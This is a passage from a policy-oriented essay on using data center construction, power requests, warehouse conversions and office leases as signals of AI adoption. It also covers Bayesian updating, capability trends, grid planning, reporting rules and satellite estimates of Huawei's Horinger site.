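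The effect of remote work is harder to remove because jobs that AI can do tend to be desk jobs, many of which people can do from home. Researchers would have to compare tenants with similar attendance, such as companies that require staff to come in at least four days a week. They should leave out AI companies and any building that a data center developer has bought.

Suppose tenants with highly exposed jobs renew for 20 percent less space, and similar tenants with less exposed jobs renew for 12 percent less. If the gap between the two groups was already 3 percentage points before 2022, the estimated effect of AI is the remaining 5 points. Lease dates make the comparison fairer, because a company that signed a five-year lease in early 2022 has to decide in early 2027 whatever it thinks of AI. Gupta and colleagues' study of remote work shows that lease records are detailed enough for this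 analysis. Five-year leases signed in the months before ChatGPT's release will come up for renewal during 2027.

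## What the signals add to a forecast

Construction spending, power approvals and lease renewals arrive on different schedules, so a forecaster has to decide how they fit together and how much each should change a forecast. The Federal Reserve note by Soto and colleagues helps with the first decision by sorting public data into three stages, from capability to productivity.

| Stage | Public data | Where the four signals fit |
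|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and costs | Length of tasks AI can complete; chip costs; Korean export prices for memory chips | None |
| Investment and adoption | Technology companies' capital spending; data center construction; computer purchases; chip production; share of firms using AI | Data center siting; power queues; land prices; warehouse conversions |
| Productivity and labor | Productivity in industries more and less exposed to AI; unemployment among young workers; layoffs and job openings | Office space and office prices |

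Of the four signals, the note uses only data center construction. Power requests would be the earliest signal in its second stage. Warehouse conversions would belong with the survey of firms using AI and would add evidence that a firm has reorganized its work. But the note puts warehousing among the industries least exposed to AI, and treats a widening productivity gap between high- and low-exposure industries as a possible sign of AI's effects. A wave of robot conversions would narrow that gap.

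Property prices are harder to classify. Soto and colleagues observe that financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI while output and employment have changed little, and they want to see whether this gap narrows. Office prices belong with the financial market data, and the amount of space tenants rent belongs with the employment data.

Soto and colleagues interpreted the evidence as a buildout because capabilities, investment and adoption were all rising while effects on jobs remained concentrated in a few areas. They would reconsider if employment in exposed groups changed lastingly, capital spending became associated with productivity gains, or the productivity gap widened. They did not list more construction, which a bubble would also produce.

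### How far a signal should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation separates two possibilities. Here it is the probability of the observation if wide use is near, divided by its probability if wide use is not near. A forecaster then updates with

*new odds* = *old odds* × *likelihood ratio*

Suppose "wide use is near" means that generative AI will assist with at least 15 percent of US work hours by the end of 2028, compared with 6.3 percent in May 2026. The probabilities in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 2, or a 33 percent chance. She gives record data center building a probability of 0.9 if wide use is near and 0.6 if it is not. Seeing it would multiply her odds by 1.5 and raise the chance to 43 percent. She gives widespread warehouse retrofits a probability of 0.4 if wide use is near and 0.05 if it is not. Seeing those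 instead would multiply her starting odds by 8 and raise the chance to 80 percent.

| Observation | Probability if wide use is near | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of wide use afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record data center building | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 43% |
| No record building | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 11% |
| Widespread retrofits | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 80% |
| No widespread retrofits | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 24% |

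With these numbers, data center building is weak evidence for wide use of AI, but its absence would be strong evidence against it. Retrofits would be strong evidence for wide use, but a lack of them lowers the chance only modestly, because companies could easily adopt AI in offices first.

The answer depends heavily on the probability that a signal appears without wide use, which is hard to estimate. The railway and fiber booms are reasons to set it as high as 0.6 for data centers. For retrofits, 0.05 may be too low, because rising wages and online shopping also lead companies to buy robots. If the forecaster used 0.2, the ratio would fall to 2 and the chance to 50 percent. She could justify a lower figure by counting only retrofits that install robot arms that can pick loose products.

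At the end of 2026, companies are building data centers at a record pace, while a few large companies account for most of the known warehouse conversions. If the forecaster treats this as record building without widespread retrofits, and the two signals are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 0.63, or about 0.95. Her forecast would be 32 percent, almost unchanged.

### Signals with a common cause

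Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each possibility. This means that once the forecaster assumes that wide use is near (or that it isn't), learning about one signal doesn't change the probability of another. Data center construction, requests for power and the price of land with a grid connection don't meet this condition, because investors' optimism drives all three.

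If each of the three signals had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying the ratios would raise the chance of wide use from 33 to 63 percent. But this would count the same optimism three times, because a power queue almost always grows during a building boom. If it grows in 95 percent of booms that precede wide use and 90 percent of other booms, its growth adds a ratio of only 1.06. The first signal would raise the forecast to 43 percent, and the queue would then raise it only to 44 percent. Land prices would probably add just as little.

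Data centers and warehouse conversions overlap less, though Amazon is a leading builder of both. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, before depreciation, at the end of 2025. If Amazon's managers became more enthusiastic about automation or had more cash, both signals could rise. Conversions by companies that build no data centers would be more independent evidence.

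### Construction time against the pace of AI

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported for METR that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would double nearly seven times during a two-year data center build, a hundredfold increase. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, and a hundred times that is 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The company that orders a data center therefore can't know what its customers will want from AI when the building opens.

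The size of this change depends heavily on which doubling time continues. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave several estimates of the doubling time, which vary with the starting year.

| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | About 300 times |
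| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 6.7 | About 100 times |

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The task lengths were less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts the date when AI reaches a given task length by only about four months.

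A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early part of the trend is a poor guide to the later part.

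A forecast of the trend can look wrong and later look about right. In January the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest task length at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had added harder tasks in the meantime.

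When AI models can complete longer tasks on a test, the tasks they can complete at work may not lengthen as much. METR's employees asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses, but even a much smaller gap would mean that the hundredfold increase overstates how much more useful AI will be to an ordinary firm when the data center opens.

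### What happens to forecasts from past lags

When basing a forecast on the lag of an older technology, it is better to split the lag into work that AI could speed up and waiting that it couldn't. Copying the whole lag assumes that people will take as long now as they did then. Suppose a manufacturer would need ten years to reorganize, with four spent designing processes, writing software and training staff, and six spent waiting for equipment to wear out and permits to arrive. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to 6.4 years, and even at a hundred times as fast it is still 6.04. For an insurance company with nine years of design and one of waiting, a tenfold speedup in design cuts the total from ten years to 1.9.

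The timetable of electrification is a better guide for manufacturers than for insurers. Construction times belong mostly in the part of a forecast that covers waiting. Construction is among the steps least likely to get shorter as models improve, unless AI also speeds up permits or building work.

Fast progress in AI can also lengthen the adoption lag. A company that redesigns its work around today's models may have to do it again in a year, so it may do better to wait, like the company in Pindyck's widget example. Owners of steam-powered factories had less reason to wait for a better electric motor.

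### Capability trends, expert surveys and economic models

Forecasters who extrapolate capability trends often expect large changes sooner than a new data center could open. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that does research better than any human team in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup from AI was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

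A gigawatt site that breaks ground in December 2026 and takes 26 months to build would open in early 2029, so new construction can't give advance warning of the events that Lifland and colleagues predict. Construction data can still help test the prediction, because companies have already started most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2028. If AI replaced millions of office workers before then, it would have to run on those sites and the existing ones. A forecaster can estimate how many agents all these sites could run, allowing for more efficient methods, and so set a limit that extrapolated capability scores don't include.

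*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected monthly forecasts from 339 experts on both AI infrastructure and use. The median expert expected AI to use 7 percent of US electricity and assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. The panel expected AI to assist with 4 percent of hours in 2025 and 8 percent in 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market question that uses the panel's wording. The 6.3 percent measured in May 2026 is slightly ahead of that path.

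The experts' record on capabilities is worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of the panel gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. The review also warns that answers depend on how a question is worded and that surveys may attract optimists. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

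Such a panel's estimates could also replace the guesses in the likelihood ratio. Researchers could ask each expert how likely AI is to assist with 18 percent of work hours if it uses 7 percent of electricity, and how likely if it uses only 3 percent. Nearly equal answers would mean that the experts consider power demand almost useless as evidence about AI use.

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) links computing to AI use in three connected parts. Investment in chips, data centers and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. Automation then raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. Adjustment costs keep companies from adding chips and other capital all at once.

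In the standard version, a single planner who foresees the future chooses all the investment, so nobody builds data centers because of mistaken expectations. Heavy building in that version is strong evidence of coming automation because the model excludes the main alternative, overbuilding by mistaken investors. An optional version lets investors be unsure how much computing automation requires and revise their beliefs as results come in. A forecaster could run it many times under different assumptions and count how often spending matched today's but wide automation did not arrive by 2030. That share could replace the 0.6 in the worked example and would be better founded, though the model's adjustment costs apply to capital and leave out much of the time firms need to reorganize.

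*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, starts from assumed paths of AI capability instead of computing capacity. In its model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030, and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. The paper models modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. A forecaster can use such a model to work out which job and output figures would distinguish the scenarios, but needs separate evidence about which capability path is likely.

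### A forecast that can be scored

The worked example can be turned into a testable forecast: in their last survey of 2028, Bick, Blandin and Deming will estimate that generative AI assists with at least 15 percent of all US work hours. Extending the expert panel's path gives about 10.5 percent for that year, so AI use would have to spread faster than the median expert expects. Traders in the small play-money prediction market gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the share would pass 15 percent as early as 2027. A one-in-three chance for the end of 2028 is therefore a defensible starting point.

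The forecast should be judged against the first published estimate, so that later revisions can't change the result. It also needs a substitute in case the survey ends or its question changes, as the Census Bureau's question did in 2025. The expert panel's organizers handle this by letting appointed experts choose a similar study.

To test whether infrastructure signals improve a forecast, forecasters should publish two probabilities, one that ignores the signals and one that uses them. They can then compare the two with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster moves from 33 to 43 percent because of data center construction and the event happens, the score improves from 0.45 to 0.32. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.11 to 0.18. The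 result of one question could be luck, so forecasters should repeat the comparison for each year and for separate industries.

The measure will become weaker as companies use more agents, because an agent that works overnight without supervision adds nothing to the hours that employees report. A second forecast could use the productivity gap that Soto and colleagues track, which is the difference in growth between high-exposure industries (information, finance, and professional and business services) and low-exposure ones. For example, the forecast could be that this gap will average at least one percentage point more in 2027 and 2028 than it did from 2015 to 2019. Forecasters should leave warehousing out of the low-exposure group, because productivity gains from robots there could obscure the effect of AI in offices.

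## What governments can do with the signals

Regulators and lawmakers can't wait until 2028 to see which forecast was more accurate. Utilities are ordering power plants now, and counties are planning budgets around data centers that haven't been built. Governments also have to decide when rules on AI and help for workers who lose jobs to it should begin, and some want to know how much computing power other countries have. The consequences of a mistake differ in each case, so a signal that is good enough for planning may be too weak to trigger a law.

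### Planning power, training and taxes

A utility that believes too many requests for power from data centers will build plants it doesn't need. Suppose it spends $2.5 billion on a one-gigawatt gas plant for a data center that never opens, and recovers the money over 30 years at 8 percent interest, or about $222 million a year. If 2 million households cover all of it, each pays about $9 a month. A real utility could probably sell some of the power and would also charge businesses part of the cost.

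If the utility believes too few requests, power becomes scarce and prices rise. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. Wiseman and McHale's *Governing the Energy Bottleneck* cites a calculation by PJM's independent market monitor that data centers raised total auction payments for 2026–27 by $7.27 billion, or 82 percent. Data centers accounted for only about 12 gigawatts of the forecast demand, but plants across the region receive the higher price, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. Some of the 12 gigawatts was for data centers that had not yet opened. If they open late or never, customers will have paid more because of a forecasting error, even though nobody built an unneeded plant.

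The right amount to build therefore depends on the costs of building too much and too little, as well as on the forecast. Suppose data centers in a region will need 20, 30, 40 or 50 gigawatts, and each outcome is equally likely. Given this forecast, a planner who thinks a missing gigawatt costs twice as much as an idle one should build for 40, while one who thinks an idle gigawatt costs twice as much as a missing one should build for 30.

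Utilities have a reason to prefer high demand forecasts, because regulators usually let them earn a return on what they build. In 2024 Microsoft, which buys power for data centers, warned that Georgia might be overestimating the centers' demand. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that this profit model, public backlash and shifting state policies are complicating attempts to weed out speculative projects.

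Congress has now changed who pays for some of these mistakes. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, makes the large computing customers it covers pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has 90 days to propose the detailed rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from one sponsor's office that data centers could contribute about $55 billion over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old policy.

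Regulators need to know what happens to each project, because a company that cancels one may be gone before the bill arrives. In October the US Energy Department told the commission that continuously tracking which projects open, shrink, are delayed or fail would help charge the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Those records would also show forecasters what share of planned projects get built, a figure they now lack.

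Construction signals are less useful for planning job training. An apprentice electrician in the US usually trains for four or five years, while a large site takes one to 3.6 years to build. A state that starts training people when permits surge will get most of its new electricians after the first wave of work is over. Warehouse conversions give affected workers better notice. Amazon's Homestead warehouse will stay closed for about two years, which is long enough to teach some of its former staff to maintain robots. For office workers, hiring figures and surveys are a better guide than physical infrastructure.

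Tax revenue from a data center can also fall quickly, because most of its value is in the servers. At Epoch AI's prices, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power costs $3.8 billion, including $2.6 billion for servers and networks. A county that taxes the full value at 1 percent collects $38 million in the first year. If the servers lose a fifth of their original value each year and the owner doesn't replace them, the county collects about $17 million in the fifth year. Wiseman and McHale also cite a warning from the credit rating agency Moody's that many AI campuses are too far from cities to convert easily to other uses.

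### Rules that start at a threshold

Lawmakers who disagree about whether AI will change the economy soon could still agree now on how the government would respond if it did. US unemployment insurance already works this way. Extra weeks of benefits start automatically in a state when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5 percent and is at least 20 percent above its recent average. A similar law could release money for retraining when AI use passes a set level, or require safety reports from any company with more than a certain amount of computing power.

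The number of data centers would be a poor trigger for worker support. In the worked example of likelihood ratios, record construction raised the estimated chance of wide AI use to only 43 percent, so a program started on that evidence alone would be unnecessary more often than not.

A law that relies on physical signals, such as data center size, may make them less reliable. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about attempts to control the money supply, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. Data center size is a useful clue to computing capacity partly because, until recently, owners had little reason to disguise it.

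Suppose a state requires a safety audit of any site above 75 megawatts. A company that wants 300 megawatts can build five sites of 60 megawatts in different counties. The five sites have the same total computing capacity, but none of them appear on the state's list of large sites. The company may pay more for land and staff, and training one model across distant sites is harder, so it would do this only if the audit were burdensome enough.

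Size thresholds vary among local rules, so developers have many to choose from. According to Wiseman and McHale, the median threshold was 25 megawatts and the highest was 500 among the special electricity contracts for large customers that one industry database tracked in September 2025. The 157 Texas sites between 25 and 75 megawatts that had yet to connect in April 2026 may include some that developers sized to stay below the state's limit, though many data centers are that size for ordinary commercial reasons. Researchers could check by comparing the number of projects just under and just over a limit before and after it took effect.

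Better definitions close some of these gaps. In November, the US Energy Information Administration proposed a data center survey that treats buildings sharing power and cooling as a single site, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). This would stop a company from splitting one campus into several sites on paper, but not from spreading its buildings across several counties. Adding up everything a company owns or rents would work better, if the government can identify the company behind each lease.

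Rules based on training compute have a different weakness, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a rule with that threshold would not have covered them.

The unemployment trigger has lasted because no single employer can do much to move a state's unemployment rate, and few would gain from trying. Support for workers should depend on measures that are similarly hard to manipulate, such as employment in exposed occupations. Safety rules could depend on direct tests of what a model can do, although developers may try to influence those as well. Infrastructure signals are best suited to triggering a study. For example, an agency could be required to publish an assessment within six months if power approvals doubled in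 a year. A false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary report, and developers would have little reason to evade the trigger.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a site. This is understandable, because a landowner who knows that the buyer is one of the world's richest companies will ask for more money. But the agreements also conceal projects at the stage when forecasters and residents would learn the most from them.

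Officials who sign nondisclosure agreements also can't share what they know with each other. If a developer offers the same 500-megawatt campus to four counties, each may plan roads, water and tax revenue around it without knowing about the other three. Wiseman and McHale mention Louisiana, where nondisclosure agreements covered some of Meta's contracts with the utility Entergy to power a $10 billion data center. Critics worried about what the project would cost other customers. State regulators approved the power supply in August 2025.

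To protect the land purchase, a state could let a nondisclosure agreement cover the developer's name until the developer has bought the land or applied for a permit. It could still require the developer to tell a state office from the start how many megawatts and how much water the project would need, and which other locations are competing for it. The office could then warn counties when they are bidding for the same campus.

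### Reporting duties in force and proposed

The EU has the broadest reporting scheme. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, data centers with at least half a megawatt of installed IT power must report each year on their energy and water use, renewable energy and reuse of waste heat. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The public sees only totals, so the scheme does little to help outsiders track particular sites.

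The US is moving in the same direction, with several overlapping rules.

| Rule | Who must report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU reporting scheme | Data centers of 0.5 MW or more | In force |
| EIA's data center survey | About 1,400 data centers of 1 MW or more | Proposed |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Utilities, on electricity sold to data centers | Signed December 3 |
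| Large-load registry in PJM | Utilities, on customers of 50 MW or more | Approved by federal regulators |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Customers requesting 75 MW or more, on similar requests elsewhere in the state | Law since 2025 |

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began with three voluntary pilot studies of data center energy use, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies operating data centers in those areas and asked each to report on at least one data center. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wanted a mandatory annual survey, and in April Warren's office announced that EIA planned a mandatory survey (*Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026).

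EIA's formal proposal of November 27 does not state whether companies would have to respond to the survey and does not list the questions, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Comments close on January 26, 2027, and EIA intends to run the survey that year. If the survey is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could decline, and the results would be hard to use as a national total.

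Even a compulsory survey would be a lagging indicator, because it would ask about the previous year and cover only existing sites. It could still improve forecasts by measuring how much of their design power data centers use. Texas sites have so far drawn less than half of their approved power, and nobody knows whether that is typical. National totals would not answer this for any particular grid, so EIA would have to publish figures by state, size and year of opening.

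States and local governments also stop construction. New York's pause on permits for large data centers and the many local moratoria of 2026 will reduce permits in those places regardless of what companies expect from AI, so forecasters should report those areas separately. They should do the same with the power approvals that Texas froze for its audit.

### The case for disclosure and the objections

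The strongest argument for disclosure is how little planners know about future demand. In 2024, Berkeley Lab projected that data centers would use between 6.7 and 12 percent of US electricity by 2028. The high estimate was almost twice the low one, for a date only four years away. *Information is Power* (2026), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, compares the present with the 1970s, when the US faced energy supply restrictions and Congress created the office that became the EIA. Governments collected better data then because bad energy forecasts had become expensive, and bad forecasts of data center demand are now expensive too.

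Companies can object that a public list of sites would help attackers. This concern is serious for details such as the layout of power equipment or which building controls the others, but weaker for location and size, because anyone can already find large sites in satellite images. According to Voltgrid News, EIA would publish only combined figures under a 2018 confidentiality law, but hackers could still target the government's database.

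Publishing only combined figures doesn't always protect trade secrets. If a state has only two large operators, each can subtract its own power use from the state total and learn the other's. Statistical agencies usually withhold totals in such cases, which leaves gaps where a few companies dominate. Publishing after a delay would help, since last year's electricity use reveals less about a company's plans than its current orders do. The biggest sites also have less to protect than companies may claim, because Epoch AI can usually estimate their IT power to within a factor of 1.4. Rivals can't see a site's mix of chips or list of customers, but a survey of energy use doesn't have to collect either.

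Cost is a weak objection to reporting requirements. EIA estimates that its form would take all respondents together 12,200 hours a year and cost them about $1.16 million, or roughly $830 per data center. Even a one-megawatt AI site costs about $38 million at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. The burden would grow if the EU, a federal agency, a state and a utility all asked for slightly different figures, so a common form would help companies more than an exemption would.

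### Watching other countries: Huawei's Horinger site

Foreign governments don't have to answer a US survey, and their companies may publish little. In China, the largest data center tenant does not file accounts with American regulators, and several large landlords have never listed their shares. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count of more than 1,000 sites comes to over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the US.

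*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn about a data center. It examines a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, mainly through satellite images. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The paper excludes the northern zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, and assesses the remaining four buildings.

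| Step | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power that the cooling could support | Satellite images of cooling units | 286 MW |
| Allowance for empty racks | A reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the wider district | About 216 MW |
| Buildings already running | Images of three of the four | 170 MW |
| Number of chips | Estimated Huawei sales four months earlier | About 113,000 |
| Computing capacity | Performance figures from Huawei | 81,000 H100 equivalents |

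Signs of activity included water vapor above a cooling tower and cars parked outside a building. Colored fringes around the fans in some images showed that the blades were turning, since a satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies partly on a local government announcement for the fourth building, which said that the builder had filed its completion papers in September. Epoch AI adds three months for installing servers and assumes the building will open in late December.

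The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger's computing capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, an almost fourfold range. Even so, Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 7 percent of its computing capacity and less than 13 percent even at the top of the range. A government that compared the two sites' megawatts would have put the figure at 18 percent, because Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of electricity.

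The images also show how much warning a government would get. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. The shell of another building was going up in February 2025, and that building was operating by August 2026. The fourth building is due to open in December, and Epoch AI expects a fifth in early 2028, which would bring the site to 141,000 H100 equivalents. One unconfirmed report describes a second phase with as many as 50 buildings.

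The weakest step is estimating the number and type of chips, which satellite images don't show. If the running buildings secretly held equipment as efficient as that in Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts would power about 200,000 H100 equivalents, well above the top of Epoch AI's range. That is unlikely at a site where Huawei showcases its own chips, but hidden equipment could matter elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the computing smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total.

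Customs records can reveal some activity that isn't visible in images. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't show which buildings they went to.

Outside observation also can't show who uses the chips or what for. Cottier and Bye think that Horinger probably serves many kinds of customer. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly to train and run large models, but a hospital running a chatbot and a weapons laboratory could both use such servers. At 40 percent of peak speed, the site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, or in 20 to 80 days across Epoch AI's range. During the run, the fans could look the same as if the computers were answering customers' questions.

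These limits determine which agreements a government could check. A ban on new sites above a gigawatt would be fairly easy to verify, because land clearing and cooling equipment are hard to hide for 20 months. Frequent images are also cheap. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so monthly pictures of a five-square-kilometer campus might cost between $900 and $20,000 a year. The federation sees satellite images as one of several methods for checking future agreements on AI. It notes that smaller data centers in cities or existing buildings may lack the features that make large ones identifiable, and a treaty that limited only large sites would encourage countries to build smaller ones.

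To enforce a limit on what developers train, or on how capable their models may become, inspectors would need access inside data centers to count chips, examine records of their use, or install monitoring equipment. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing without a "Know Your Customer" system, in which suppliers check who their buyers or renters are. That would help with Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad, but it would reveal nothing about Horinger, where Huawei owns both the chips and the building.

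### When to act before construction

Building infrastructure limits a government's later choices most when the assets last longest. A gas plant ordered today could still be running in the 2060s. Wiseman and McHale report that the US government has kept costly coal plants from closing, citing AI's needs, and has reached an $80 billion deal for nuclear power. Those commitments would remain even if demand from AI fell short of expectations.

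Governments also have the most bargaining power before work begins. A developer needs a permit and a grid connection, and often wants a tax break, so it may accept conditions on location, minimum payments, reporting or cutting its power use during shortages. Once the site is open, the company has spent its money and the county depends on the tax revenue. Equipment for cutting power use quickly is also easier to design into a new building than to add to one that runs day and night.

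Chips give governments another chance to regulate data centers, because they make up most of the cost and owners replace them after several years. A rule about who may buy advanced chips, or what records owners must keep, can take effect at the next replacement even if the building is decades old. Governments can wait longer still to regulate how people use AI, since those rules apply as easily to software in an old data center as in a new one. Waiting has value here, as it did for Pindyck's widget company. But companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars will probably fight later restrictions harder than they would have fought early ones.

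A moratorium is useful only if the government uses the delay. Developers can return with the same plans when it ends, or move to a state without one, which may help local residents but does little to change national demand. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) reports that the act Congress passed in December cuts red tape for power and infrastructure projects and charges data centers for transmission. Faster permits would give regulators less warning before a planned data center is built.

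If AI automates most office work before 2029, as some forecasters expect, limits on new construction would come too late. Governments would have to regulate how owners use sites already running or under construction.
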